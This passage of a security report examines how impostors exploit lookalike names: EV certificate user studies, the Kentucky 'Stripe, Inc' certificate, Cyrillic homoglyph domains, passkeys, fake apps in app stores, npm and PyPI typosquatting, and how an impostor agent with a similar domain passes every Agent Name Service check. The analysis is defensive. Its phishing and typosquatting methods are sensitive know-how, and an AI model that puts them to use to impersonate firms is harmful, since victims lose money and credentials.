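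At about the same time, Jackson, Simon and colleagues ran the first test of EV, reported in *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (2007). They divided 27 people into three groups. One group read Internet Explorer 7's help text about its green bar and then saw the bar on the real sites, another saw the bar with no explanation, and a control group never saw it. Everyone judged 12 sites.

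The green bar gave no significant help against either attack. Lookalike domains fooled people 48% of the time when the browser gave no warning, and 11% when it displayed a yellow "suspicious page" warning. Fake browser windows drawn inside a web page, with a false address bar, fooled them 63% of the time. The help text made people more likely to accept both real and fake sites. Several people had read that the browser warned about phishing and concluded that a page without a warning must be fine.

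With about nine people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large benefit from EV. Phillip Hallam-Baker of the certificate authority VeriSign, in an exchange that Staikos (2007) reproduces, objected that the fake window attacked Internet Explorer 7's display, not the EV concept. The distinction is fair, but an identity check aimed at people can only work through some display.

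The two v's fooled fewer people in this study than in the 2006 one, which Jackson and colleagues attribute to the font. Firefox on a Mac left no gap between the letters, while Internet Explorer on Windows left one. One participant was fooled after ignoring the address bar and opening the certificate details, where the font had no gap.

### A test on millions of Chrome users

Thompson, Shelton and colleagues ran a far larger test at Google, reported in *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019). For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the EV company name from 1% of users and kept it for another 1%, with millions of people in each group. A real EV site without its company name looks like a perfect impostor site, so if people relied on the name, some of those who didn't see it should have held back.

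| Measured on EV sites | Company name shown | Company name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Page visits on which users submitted a form | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Card suggestions that users accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Page visits that ended with a closed tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Page visits on which users opened the site information panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. People who saw the name clicked on it more often, perhaps by accident or out of curiosity, but rarely did anything in the panel that opened. Among the 20 most visited EV sites, one had slightly fewer visits when its name disappeared.

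The experiment included only real sites with nothing else about them that looked wrong, so it could not have detected whether a missing company name makes people look harder at an address that is already odd. Google was also studying a feature of its own browser, but the measures were sensible, and if millions of users had depended on the name, its absence would probably have affected whether they submitted forms.

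In a separate survey, Thompson and colleagues showed 1,180 Americans a Google login page at `accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com`, where the registered domain is `tinyurl.com`, a link-shortening service. When asked which site it was, 85% said Google and 13% identified it by its address. The survey compared seven address bar designs, most of them meant to draw attention to the registered domain. None significantly changed how comfortable people felt about logging in. *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators* (Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) likewise found that people were confident they could read a site's identity from its address but were easy to mislead.

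Thompson and colleagues concluded that browsers should interrupt people when an address looks suspicious, instead of relying on them to notice a badge. The two experiments from 2007 support this, since explicit warnings changed people's behaviour in both. But a warning has to be hard to dismiss. In the 2006 study, 15 of the 22 participants clicked "OK" on a pop-up certificate warning without reading it.

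### Two companies called Stripe, Inc

The user studies suggest that few people would notice if a fake site lacked an EV name. Ian Carroll, a security researcher, showed in 2017 that a fake site could have one. He registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and got an EV certificate in that name for `stripe.ian.sh`. The well-known payment company of the same name is incorporated in Delaware. Bramus (2018), in *Extended Validation Is Broken*, quotes Carroll as saying that he spent $100 on the company, $77 on the certificate and less than an hour on the work. He received the certificate about 48 hours after forming the company.

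All of this was lawful. Burton explains in *Final part of phishing with EV* that each US state runs its own company register, so a name taken in Delaware may be free in Kentucky. The certificate was accurate and included the jurisdiction, but browsers displayed only the company name and the country. According to Willison (2017), in *12th December 2017*, Safari hid the web address completely and displayed "Stripe, Inc" in its place, so an attacker would not even have needed a convincing domain.

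Thompson and colleagues later tested whether people would notice a wrong country code, a clue that Carroll's certificate would not have given them. They showed Americans a PayPal login page and Britons an HSBC one, and for some participants they changed the country code in the EV label to Mexico's, Russia's or Brazil's. At most 8% of any American group and 5% of any British group mentioned the code. One participant wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

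Comodo CA, which had issued Carroll's certificate, revoked it in March 2018. The company, which later became Sectigo, said in *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* (2018) that the revocation was a mistake, because Carroll had not tried to deceive anyone with the certificate. It apologised and offered a replacement. Carroll had meanwhile got another certificate from GoDaddy, which revoked that one too.

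The second certificate started an argument on a Mozilla mailing list about what an identity check should guarantee. Hardeman (2018), in *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky*, agreed that GoDaddy had broken no rule, but thought ordinary people who read "Stripe" expect the payment company and are misled by any other use of the name. Wayne Thayer of Mozilla pointed to a rule requiring authorities to revoke a certificate within 24 hours if they find its contents "inaccurate or misleading". Eric Mill replied that the certificate correctly described a registered company, and asked why the payment company deserved the name more than Carroll did.

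Ryan Sleevi further argued that if a certificate can mislead because somebody else has the same name, authorities would have to search for similar names before issuing anything, and a small firm could lose its certificate when a more famous one turned up. The domain name system has a formal procedure for such disputes, while the certificate authorities were deciding case by case. DigiCert (2018), for example, said it checked each EV order against its own earlier certificates and contacted the existing holder if the name was already there, but admitted that its process for resolving a conflict was not well defined. Such a check also misses certificates issued by other authorities.

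Hardeman and Mill each had a point. A certificate can be accurate and still mislead most of the people who read it, and preventing that means deciding which company the public has in mind, something a company register doesn't record.

### The other apple.com

In the same year Xudong Zheng registered a lookalike of `apple.com`. The domain was `xn--80ak6aa92e.com`, written in punycode, which encodes domain names in other alphabets using only plain letters, digits and hyphens. It decodes to five Cyrillic letters that looked identical to "apple" in the fonts of Chrome and Firefox.

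As a defence against mixed alphabets, browsers already displayed a name in its punycode form if it combined, for example, one Cyrillic letter with four Latin ones. Zheng (2017) explains in *Phishing with Unicode Domains* that this rule did not catch names written entirely in Cyrillic. Zheng reported the problem to Chrome and Firefox on 20 January 2017, and Google released a fix in Chrome 58 that spring.

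Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* sets out the browser's current rules. Chrome shows punycode if every letter in a label resembles a Latin one and the top-level domain isn't associated with the letters' own alphabet, so the same Cyrillic letters may still appear normally under `.ru`. It also converts each name to a "skeleton", so that characters that look alike become the same character, and compares the result with a list of popular domains. If the skeleton matches one of the top 500 domains or a site the user has recently spent time on, Chrome blocks the page with a full-screen warning.

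Because Chrome compares new names with the user's history, it could protect a regular customer of Marlow Pumps even though the firm will never be on a list of the top 500 sites. The rule doesn't catch affixes, because the extra word in `marlowpumps-billing.example` gives that name a different skeleton.

Mozilla chose not to follow Chrome. Its *IDN Display Algorithm* argues that domain registries must stop their customers from cheating each other, because a browser can't do so without treating non-Latin alphabets as second class. In 2005 Mozilla had briefly displayed every international name as punycode, which made the names unreadable to the people they were meant for. The later policy, however, lets some lookalikes through. Krebs on Security (2018) reported that a researcher had a valid certificate for a Cyrillic lookalike of `ca.com`, the address of a large software company, and that Firefox,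 unlike the other main browsers, displayed it as the real address. Mozilla's *IDN spoofing*, a request for a check like Chrome's, was still open in August 2025.

### Why browsers dropped the signs

Browser makers stopped showing the EV company name in the address bar because of the studies and the Stripe case. Safari was first, and Hunt wrote in *Extended Validation Certificates are Dead* in September 2018 that the change left EV's usefulness "as good as non-existent". Chrome and Firefox followed in autumn 2019, and their users then had to click to see the name.

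The certificate authorities thought browsers were wrong to hide the sign that a site had an EV certificate. Their main evidence was *Understanding the Role of Extended Validation Certificates in Internet Abuse* (Saltaformaggio and Konte, 2019), a Georgia Institute of Technology study of links between EV certificates and criminal sites. Sectigo's *Study Finds 99 Percent Probability That Websites with Company Branded Address Bars* reported that a site with an EV certificate was over 99% likely to be free of such links. Sectigo sponsored the research and sells the certificates. In *Root Causes 32* (2019), a Sectigo podcast, the presenters called it a paradox that browsers were hiding such a good sign.

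The two sides were measuring different things. Suppose 10,000 sites have EV certificates and one of them is fraudulent, while a million sites have none and 20,000 of those are fraudulent. A company name in the address bar would then be excellent evidence that a site is honest. But almost all fraudulent sites would show no company name, and neither would 980,000 honest ones. The missing name would help a victim only if they remembered that their bank used to have one and noticed it was gone. The Chrome experiment tested roughly whether users notice a missing name, and found very little evidence that they do.

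Another reason criminals rarely used EV is that few people noticed when the company name was missing, so a free DV certificate was enough. If browsers had taught everyone to insist on the name, more criminals might have done what Carroll did.

Chrome labeled encrypted pages "Secure" until 2018, then dropped the word and kept the padlock icon. In June 2019 the FBI warned people not to trust a website just because it had a lock icon or `https`. Google's researchers found in 2021 that only 11% of the people they studied understood precisely what the padlock meant, and in September 2023 Chrome replaced it with a neutral settings symbol. Encryption had become common enough that a browser could warn users about unencrypted pages instead of marking encrypted ones.

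### Article 45

By contrast, the European Union's regulation on electronic identification, eIDAS, provides for qualified website certificates, which contain a verified legal identity and come from authorities that member states supervise. A revised Article 45, in force since May 2024, requires browsers to recognise these certificates and display the identity data in a user-friendly way. Small browser companies are exempt for their first five years.

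The fiercest objection concerned surveillance more than lookalikes. In late 2023, hundreds of security researchers, along with Mozilla and others, warned that governments could use the rule to force browsers to trust a certificate authority that then helped those governments intercept traffic. The final text lets browser makers choose how to secure domains and encryption, and take precautions against a certificate when they have substantiated concerns about a breach. It also gave the European Commission until May 2025 to set technical standards for the certificates.

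The duty to show verified identities was still law in 2026, but the evidence gives little reason to expect much protection from it. Member states keep separate company registers, so the Stripe problem could recur between countries. A new display might work better than the old one, especially if it interrupted people when something was wrong, but the article only requires browsers to display an identity when there is one. Sites don't have to get a qualified certificate, so an impostor could use a DV certificate and appear without a verified name, as most honest sites do.

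### Finding impostors in the certificate logs

Certificate transparency, a system of public, append-only logs of issued certificates, gives defenders a useful tool that email lacks. Since April 2018, Chrome has rejected newly issued certificates that lack proof of logging. The system's designers mainly wanted to expose authorities that issue a certificate for a real domain to the wrong party. But because nearly every impostor needs a certificate, the logs also list new lookalike names, often before the first victim sees them. Lynch used the logs to count the "PayPal" certificates.

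Marlow Pumps could have a program watch the logs for its name. A search for `marlowpumps` would find `marlowpumps-billing.example`, and the program could also look for misspellings. By the formula given earlier, an eleven-letter name like this one has 846 variants one edit away under a single ending. Buying them all would be impractical, but checking each new certificate against the list takes very little computation.

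Monitoring the logs would still miss some impostors. The owner of `invoice-desk.example` can get a wildcard certificate for `*.invoice-desk.example`, which covers `marlowpumps.invoice-desk.example` without that name appearing in a log. A display name copied onto an unrelated domain will not appear either. A match does not prove fraud, since `marlowpumps-spares.example` may belong to an honest distributor. Someone at the firm has to look at the site and, if it is fraudulent, persuade a hosting company or registrar to take it down. The site can go on collecting payments until then.

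### Origin binding

The strongest protection against similar domains is origin binding, which ties a login credential to the domain where the user created it. Software won't use the credential on any other domain, so the protection doesn't depend on people noticing the difference.

Password managers store each password with its domain and, as Chromium's description puts it, won't fill one into a domain that is not exactly right. When Zheng's fake apple.com appeared, the security company Sophos pointed out that a password manager would not match the real Apple password to the Cyrillic name. The two names look alike but are different strings. A user can still override this protection by copying the password and pasting it into the fake page.

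Passkeys close that loophole. A passkey is a pair of keys that the user's device creates for one site. The site stores the public key and the device, or the user's password manager, keeps the private one. Logging in works like this:

1. The site sends a random challenge and the domain whose passkey it wants.
2. The browser checks that this domain matches the address the user is actually visiting, or is a parent of it within the same registered domain.
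3. The device looks for a passkey for that domain and asks the user to approve, for example with a fingerprint.
4. The device signs data that includes the challenge, a hash of the domain and the address that the browser recorded.
5. The site checks the signature with its stored public key, and checks that the challenge and the address are its own.

Suppose Marlow Pumps offers passkeys to its customers, and one of them lands on `marlowpumps-billing.example`. If the impostor asks for the passkey of `marlowpumps.example`, the browser refuses at step 2. If it asks for a passkey for its own domain, the device has none. Relaying a fresh challenge from the real site doesn't help, because step 2 still fails and even a completely deceived customer has no secret to hand over. The same relay does work against a one-time code sent by text message, because the customer can read out the code or type it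 anywhere.

In 2018 Google said that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017, when it began requiring physical security keys, which use the same binding. It published no comparison group, but because attackers target Google constantly, the result suggests that the binding protects strongly against phishing.

Origin binding protects only people who have already registered with the real site. A new customer who reaches the impostor first can create a working passkey there, bound to the wrong domain. Origin binding also covers only logging in. An impostor doesn't need a password to send a fake invoice requesting a bank transfer, and Jackson and colleagues made the same point about a fake page requesting a social security number.

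Account recovery is the other weak point. People lose their phones, so most sites keep another way in, such as a password, an emailed link or a call to a help desk. An impostor can claim that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for the password instead. Schechter and colleagues did something similar when they replaced the missing image with a maintenance notice, which 58 of 60 people accepted. If the site still lets that password open the account, the passkey does not stop the impostor. When a stranger buys an expired domain, a password manager will offer the old password to the new owner, because the domain name matches exactly. A passkey is safer in this case, since the new owner receives only a signature that no other site will accept.

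## App stores and package registries: signed software under misleading names

Anyone can put up a website, but an app normally reaches an iPhone only after a reviewer at Apple has approved it. App stores therefore show how well review can keep out lookalike names. By contrast, almost anyone can publish within minutes to a package registry, a public library from which programmers install code by name.

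### What the signature on an app covers

Code signing lets a device check which key signed a program and whether anyone has changed the program since. On Android it works like this:

1. The developer packs the code, icon and display name into one file with an application identifier, such as `com.whatsapp`.
2. A signing tool computes hashes of the contents and signs them with a private key. It adds the public key to the file, in a certificate that needs no outside authority.
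3. The phone checks the signature against that public key before it installs the app.
4. If a later file has the same identifier, the phone accepts it as an update only if the same key signed it, or a new key that the old one has approved.

The last step protects people who already have the real app, because an impostor can't replace WhatsApp on their phones without WhatsApp's signing key. Like a petname attached to a key, this protection depends on a correct first introduction. When someone installs WhatsApp for the first time, their phone has no earlier key to compare.

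Apple also acts as an authority, checking developers' identities, issuing their certificates and signing the copy of each app that its store delivers. On both systems the signature covers the icon and display name along with the code, but it only shows that nobody has altered them since signing. If an impostor named an app "WhatsApp", the signature would cover that name too.

### Which names the stores keep unique

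| Name | Apple's App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Application identifier | One app only | One app only |
| App name that people see | Must differ from every other app's | Several apps may share it |
| Developer name | Legal name of the person or organisation | A name the developer chooses |

A rule that names must be unique blocks only exact copies, so the stores rely on reviewers to catch similar names. Apple's reviewers run each app and check it against the company's guidelines, which ban copycats and hidden features. Google combines automated scans with human review. At both stores, reviewers see how the app behaves on the day they review it, and they have to recognise when a name belongs to someone else.

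In November 2017, Reddit users found an app called "Update WhatsApp Messenger" on Google Play. Its developer name looked the same as the real app's, "WhatsApp Inc.", but Sophos' *What's in a name?* (2017) explains that the impostor had added a non-breaking space to the end. The space was invisible on the page but appeared in the page's web address as `%C2%A0`. According to ITPro's *'Millions' download fake WhatsApp app*, the special character got past a check for duplicate names. More than a million people downloaded the fake and received a bundle of ads, as Morris (2017) reported in *An Extremely Convincing WhatsApp Fake Was Downloaded More Than 1 Million Times*. Google could have caught this by stripping invisible characters before comparing names.

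Apple's reviewers approved the "LassPass Password Manager" app in early 2024. Its name differed by one letter from LastPass, a popular password manager, and a fake could have collected all of a customer's passwords. Intego's *Apple is distributing a fake LastPass password manager in the App Store* found file dates suggesting a build date of 16 January, and user reviews calling the app a fake from 4 February. LastPass warned its customers on 7 February, and Apple removed the app the next day. Apple also expelled the developer, according to MacRumors' *Fake LastPass App Sneaks Past Apple's Review Team* (2024).

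*Warning* (Kosak, 2024), the company's notice to customers, listed the differences between the two pages. The fake app had one rating and the real one had 52,300. The fake's developer was "Parvati Patel" and the real app's was "LogMeIn, Inc.", so neither name contained the word LastPass. A careful customer who checked only the developer name could have rejected both apps, much as an EV certificate for "Intuit Inc." could put off a visitor to `mint.com`.

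### Imitations of AI apps

Imitation is especially easy when the real product has no app in the store. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but had no iPhone app until May 2023. Imitations appeared in the meantime, and heise's *App Store* says the problem subsided once the official app was released. Google Play had imitations too. Sophos' *FleeceGPT mobile apps target AI curious to rake in cash* describes one called "Chat GBT" that asked for payment after three uses.

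OpenAI launched its video app Sora in the United States and Canada in autumn 2025. People elsewhere who searched for "Sora 2" found about a dozen impostor apps with that name, one of them ninth in Apple's photo and video chart, according to *Sora 2 clones start flooding the App Store worldwide* (Mendes, 2025). By 5 October all of them had either left the store or gone back to their old names, so some were existing apps that had been renamed. eMarketer's *Sora copycats expose a growing App Store scam economy* cites estimates of nearly 300,000 installs and more than $160,000 in revenue before Apple stepped in. That is about 53 cents per install, so most people who installed a fake probably paid nothing.

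In November 2025 Apple added a rule against using another developer's icon, brand or product name in an app's name or icon without permission, but the practice has continued. *Not Muse in the App Store* (Tsai, 2026) collects examples from September 2026. One was "App for Instagram º", eleventh in the Mac store's download chart, where the added symbol presumably satisfies Apple's uniqueness rule. Another, "Muse AI", was in twentieth place and had a description copied almost line by line from Muse, Meta's AI agent app, which wasn't in the Mac store. Apple soon removed "Muse AI", but the Instagram imitation was still there a day later.

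An official app helps, but imitations can still succeed. heise also reports that a ChatGPT imitation climbed the charts long after the official app came out. It was called "AI Chatbot", and its developers put "OpenAI", "ChatGPT" and "GPT-5" in the subtitle and charged up to €7 a week. Apple removed it after press reports, but it later came back.

### Apps that change after approval

On 30 November 2026, the researcher Hussein Saleh searched Apple's App Store for "ads manager", the name of Meta's app for businesses that advertise on Facebook. The first result, above the real app, was a paid advertisement for "AdCampaign Analytics", a two-week-old app with no ratings and an icon like Meta's. In *Fake Apps Bypass Apple App Review, Then Rank First as Apple Ads*, Saleh (2026) counted 19 such fakes released in 12 days.

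Apple's reviewers had approved these apps as harmless tools. Tsai (2026), in *Fake Meta Ads Manager in the App Store*, quotes Saleh's list: a quotes tool, a shop ledger and an audience map. After approval, the developers used a remote switch to turn each app into "Meta Ads Manager". The app then opened Facebook's genuine login page in its built-in browser and took the session cookies, which keep a user logged in. Checking the address wouldn't have helped, because the page was Facebook's. Two-factor authentication didn't help either, since the app could wait for the victim to finish logging in.

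Saleh had reported the same scheme in July 2025. Apple removed those apps one at a time but closed the report as out of scope. In 2026 it removed all 19 fakes the day after Saleh published. Heer (2026), in a post with the same title as Saleh's, notes that each fake came from a different developer account, so expelling developers is probably a weak deterrent.

### How much review prevents

Apple says it rejected more than 371,000 submissions in 2025 for copying other apps, spamming or misleading users, the Chinese financial site 中财网 reports in *苹果App Store加密诈骗被诉 用户损失180万美元* (2026). Even if only a tenth of those were lookalikes, review would have stopped tens of thousands. But the number of rejections doesn't show what share of lookalikes gets through. Jeff Johnson, a Mac developer whom Tsai quotes, says he finds new scams in the store whenever he looks, and he infers that most never receive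 any publicity. Tsai agrees, adding that reporters mostly notice fakes that reach the top of the charts. Their reasoning is sound, but nobody outside Apple has a random sample of its apps to measure the rate.

The impostors' behaviour is better evidence that review has some effect. The people behind the Meta fakes had to build working decoys, obtain many accounts and buy advertisements, whereas the owner of `marlowpumps-billing.example` needs only a domain and a free certificate. Review makes imitation harder but also more rewarding, since people trust what they find in a reviewed store.

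Three people sued Apple in July 2026, saying they lost about $1.8 million in Bitcoin because they trusted a fake "Sparrow Wallet" app (Chawake, 2026, *Apple faces lawsuit after fake Sparrow Wallet app drains $1.8 million*). The real Sparrow Wallet runs only on desktop computers. The losses occurred between May and August 2025, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *App Store假冒比特币钱包应用致用户损失180万美元，苹果遭起诉*). Sparrow's developer, Craig Raw, had complained publicly about a fake in January 2024, weeks after first reporting it. Apple says it took "swift action" against the imitators and closed their accounts (Sellers, 2026, *Apple responds to lawsuit involving the Sparrow Wallet app*).

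Raw also tried to protect the name by submitting a placeholder app that told people Sparrow had no iPhone version. Apple, whose review process had let fakes through, flagged Raw's account for termination over alleged dishonesty, then reversed the decision.

### Package registries, where anyone may publish

Most software includes code that strangers wrote and shared. Programmers get much of it from npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and PyPI, the main one for Python. A programmer types a command such as `pip install requests`, and the tool fetches the package with exactly that name, along with any others it needs. A package can run code during installation, so mistyping one letter of the name can give a stranger access to the computer before the programmer has seen a logo or a developer name.

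In a 2016 bachelor's thesis, Nikolai Tschacher, a student at the University of Hamburg, measured how often this happens. Tschacher published 214 packages on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, mostly under names close to popular ones. Each contained a harmless program that reported to a university server when it ran. Reports came from 17,289 internet addresses, and at least 43.6% of them came from programs running with administrator rights, enough to take over the whole machine. The number of people affected may differ from the number of addresses, since an office may share one address and an automated server may use several.

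The most popular of these packages was `urllib2`, the correctly spelled name of a module that came with Python 2, so people were trying to install something they already had.

Criminals soon used the method. In July 2017 somebody published about 40 imitations on npm, including `crossenv`, a copy of the popular `cross-env`. The copy sent the attacker the user's environment variables, where programmers often keep passwords. npm counted about 700 downloads of `crossenv` but estimated that at most 50 were real installations, because mirror sites automatically copy every new package. Download counts for obscure packages can therefore greatly overstate how many people installed them.

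*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) examined 174 malicious packages used in real attacks between 2015 and 2019. Of these, 61% imitated an existing name, and the packages stayed available for 209 days on average. *Beyond Typosquatting* (Neupane, Holmes and colleagues, 2023) sorted more than 1,200 documented attacks into 13 kinds of name confusion. Many relied on meaning, for example by adding a plausible word to a real name, so a spelling check would have missed them. Attackers have since registered package names that language models invent, and npm also has lookalikes of packages for AI agents' tools.

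### What the registries tried

Late in 2017 npm began to refuse a new name that differs from an existing one only in punctuation. The rule would have stopped `crossenv`. PyPI ignores punctuation too, and also treats l, i and 1 as the same character, and o and 0. It refuses the names of Python's own modules. Suppose Marlow Pumps publishes a package called `marlow-pumps`, which lets customers' software look up spare parts:

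| New name | npm's 2017 rule | PyPI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| `marlowpumps` | Refuses | Refuses |
| `mar1ow-pumps` | Accepts | Refuses |
| `marlow-pmups` | Accepts | Accepts |
| `marlow-pumps-billing` | Accepts | Accepts |

A stricter rule would refuse many legitimate names, since short names in a registry of millions are bound to resemble each other. *Defending Against Package Typosquatting* (Taylor, Vaidya and colleagues, 2020) instead tests a tool that warns programmers when a rarely used package has a name similar to a popular one. The tool flagged up to 99.4% of known cases and raised a warning on at most 0.5% of installs. At that rate, a project that pulls in 1,000 packages could still produce five warnings, nearly all of them false. The tool was designed around recorded attacks, so it may do worse against new ones.

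npm has offered scopes since 2014. Only the owner of the scope `@marlowpumps` can publish `@marlowpumps/parts`, so a programmer who knows the right scope can trust everything under it. This moves the problem up a level, because an impostor can register `@marlow-pumps`. In December 2024 the security company Sonatype reported a package under `@typescript_eslinter`, an imitation of the real scope `@typescript-eslint`.

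Trusted publishing, which PyPI introduced in 2023 and npm in 2025, protects the real package. The owner registers a code repository and build process with the registry. When the process runs, its hosting service issues a signed statement identifying it, and the registry accepts the statement and returns a credential that expires within minutes. The owner no longer needs a long-lasting password that a thief could steal. But the owner of `marlow-pumps-billing` can set up trusted publishing for that name just as easily, in the same way that an impostor can set up DMARC for a similar domain.

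Attackers can also do serious harm by taking over a package's real name. In September 2025 a maintainer of several very popular npm packages received an email from `npmjs.help`, a lookalike of the registry's domain, `npmjs.com`, and entered a password and a one-time code on the fake site. The attacker then added malicious code to 18 packages, including `chalk` and `debug`, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. Everyone who installed them had typed the correct name. A passkey would have stopped this attack.

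Takedown has become much faster. PyPI reported that in 2025 it dealt with 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day. These times are measured from when the malware was reported, while the 209 days in the older study are measured from publication, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. Sometimes removal can't keep up. In March 2024, as attackers uploaded more than 500 malicious packages, many with misspelled names, PyPI stopped accepting new users and projects for about ten hours, which also kept honest newcomers from publishing.

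### Android's identity requirement

Until 2026 an Android user could install an app from outside Google Play without anyone knowing who had made it. In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to register. According to Keep Android Open, a campaign against the plan, developers must pay a fee, accept Google's terms, and provide government identification, evidence of the private signing key and a list of their application identifiers. Registration links a verified person or organisation to a key, and the key to an identifier. Google compared it to an airport ID check, which is separate from bag screening.

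Since 30 September 2026, apps from participating stores have had to come from verified developers before people in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand can install them on certified Android devices (Keverenge 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). Google plans to extend the rules worldwide in January 2027, and people who still want an unverified app will have to complete several steps and wait 24 hours (Simons 2026, *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). Google says the extra steps are meant to protect people being pressured by scammers. The 24-hour wait could well help, because such scams depend on urgency.

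The identity check doesn't cover the display name, so a fraudster could register truthfully and then publish an app called "Marlow Pumps Billing". Registration does make it easier to ban a person rather than just a key, and it gives the police a name to start from. But Apple already checks developers' identities, and the people behind the Meta fakes still had 19 accounts. Google Play also checks developers' identities, yet a fake Chrome browser was found there in October 2026, as Gangwar (2026) mentions in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*.

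Google's main evidence for the rule was its own finding of over 50 times more malware in apps from internet sources outside its store than in apps on Google Play. That figure covers all malware, not just imitations. Google Play also had both identity checks and app review, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of identity checks alone. Two months of enforcement in four countries is too short a period to measure that effect.

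The strongest objections come from F-Droid, a volunteer-run catalogue of free and open-source Android apps. Keep Android Open quotes it as calling the rule an "existential threat". F-Droid builds many of its apps from public source code and signs them with its own key. It argued in September 2025 that it couldn't force volunteer authors to register with Google, and that registering their application identifiers itself would mean taking control of other people's apps. Some independent developers also don't want to identify themselves to Google, a concern that matters most to those who make tools for evading censorship.

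The 24-hour route exists, so the campaign goes too far when it describes a block with no way out. But that route puts the burden on the wrong people. A fraudster can avoid the wait by registering with a borrowed identity, while an honest volunteer who won't register has to ask every new user to go through it.

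## Agent identity schemes, 2024 to 2026: what each one binds to a key

Two protocols have become common for connecting AI agents. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to let models use outside tools and data. Google published Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to let agents from different companies hand each other work. Courtney and colleagues point out that neither protocol settles who an agent is or whether to trust it. Engineers have since proposed many identity schemes, each of which ties a cryptographic key to something such as a domain, a company's registration code or an entry on a blockchain, so that other programs can check an agent's identity.

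Agent Name Service (ANS), the source of the $50,000 invoice example, has one of the most detailed designs. It combines checks that other schemes use separately, so it is useful for seeing how many checks a lookalike can pass.

### The first draft of Agent Name Service

*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposed agent names with up to six parts. One of its examples is `a2a://textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1.hipaa`, which gives the protocol, agent, main ability, provider, version and an optional extra label.

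Such an identifier contained a readable company name, so somebody had to decide who could use `AcmeCorp`. Huang and colleagues gave part of this job to a registration authority, which would check the applicant's legal entity, perhaps with human review. They also recommended a governing body like ICANN, which coordinates domain names, to stop two providers from registering the same name. That would not have prevented similar names, since a fraudster could have set up a company called AcmeCorp Billing and asked for `AcmeCorp-Billing`.

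The 2026 version of ANS dropped the provider's name from its identifiers, which now contain only a version number and a domain, as in `ans://v1.0.0.sentiment-analyzer.example.com`. The domain name system already determines who owns each domain, so ANS no longer needs a new body to allocate names. The change also made the check on the legal entity optional.

### How registration works in version 2

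Suppose Marlow Pumps wants to register an invoicing agent at `invoices.marlowpumps.example`:

1. The firm sends a registration authority the domain, a version number, a display name, at least one address where the agent accepts connections, and a request for a certificate.
2. The authority checks that the firm controls the domain, using the same automated method as Let's Encrypt.
3. The authority gets two certificates for the firm. A public certificate authority issues the server certificate, which covers the domain. A private one issues the identity certificate, which covers the full name with its version number.
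4. The authority writes a signed record of the registration to a transparency log, like those for web certificates.
5. The authority sends the firm the certificates and some DNS records to publish. One record links to the log entry, and another contains a fingerprint of the server certificate.

The agent needs two certificates because industry rules don't let public certificate authorities put names beginning with `ans://` in website certificates. Having two also lets the firm keep its server certificate when it updates the agent, while each new version gets its own identity certificate and log entry.

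The version number is only what the firm declares. The project's design document, *Agent Name Service*, describes it as "not a cryptographic binding to the running code". But the introduction to the code, GoDaddy's *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, says that the certificate "records which code is running". Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem*, also writes that businesses can verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. Sine is chief strategy and legal officer at the domain company GoDaddy, which contributed to the standard. If the design document is right, a supplier could register version 1.0.0 and run something else. Courtney and colleagues list proofs about running software as future work.

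The log makes it hard to hide or rewrite a registration. Its operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root, which the operator signs. To prove that the log contains an entry, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the client recomputes the root and compares it with the signed one. A proof for a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes. For a billion entries, that is about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

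### The Bronze, Silver and Gold checks

Before connecting to an agent, a client can make up to three checks:

| Level | What the client checks | What the added check guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The server certificate is valid for the domain | A stranger who doesn't control the domain |
| Silver | The certificate also matches the fingerprint in the domain's DNS records | A certificate authority that issued a certificate to the wrong party |
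| Gold | The transparency log also contains the registration | A forged or altered registration |

The Silver check depends on DNSSEC, which lets domain owners sign their DNS records so that others can detect forged ones. Many domains don't use it. Registration authorities warn applicants without DNSSEC but still register them, and clients must then ignore the fingerprint and rely on the Bronze check.

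Courtney and colleagues explain that a level describes what the client checked and isn't a grade the authority gives the agent, so two clients can reach different levels with the same agent. A label such as "Gold verified" could therefore mislead people much as the padlock did.

A company that runs both the registration authority and the log could forge log entries. Courtney and colleagues' main defence is to publish the log's root on a separate public ledger.

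### An impostor with a similar domain

Suppose the owner of `marlowpumps-billing.example` registers an agent at `invoices.marlowpumps-billing.example` and contacts a customer's payment agent. The payment agent has never dealt with Marlow Pumps and has no domain on file for the company.

| Step | What the impostor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Domain control | Proves that it controls its own domain | Pass |
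| Server certificate | Gets one for its own domain | Pass |
| Identity certificate | Creates a key pair and requests a certificate for its own versioned name | Pass |
| Display name | Enters "Marlow Pumps Invoicing" | Accepted |
| Log entry | Lets the authority record the registration | Pass |
| Bronze | Presents the server certificate | Pass |
| Silver | Signs its DNS records and publishes the fingerprint | Pass |
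| Gold | Points to the log entry | Pass |
| Proof of the key | Signs with its own private key when it connects | Pass |
| Later monitoring | Leaves its records unchanged | Pass |

The display name is not part of the identifier, and the design document does not require display names to be unique, so the impostor could use the real firm's exact display name. That name would be the only false information in the log, since the owner of the domain did register the agent.

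The monitoring service wouldn't catch the impostor either. It compares an agent's current DNS records and description file with what the log recorded, so it can detect a hijacked agent but not one that was fraudulent from the start.

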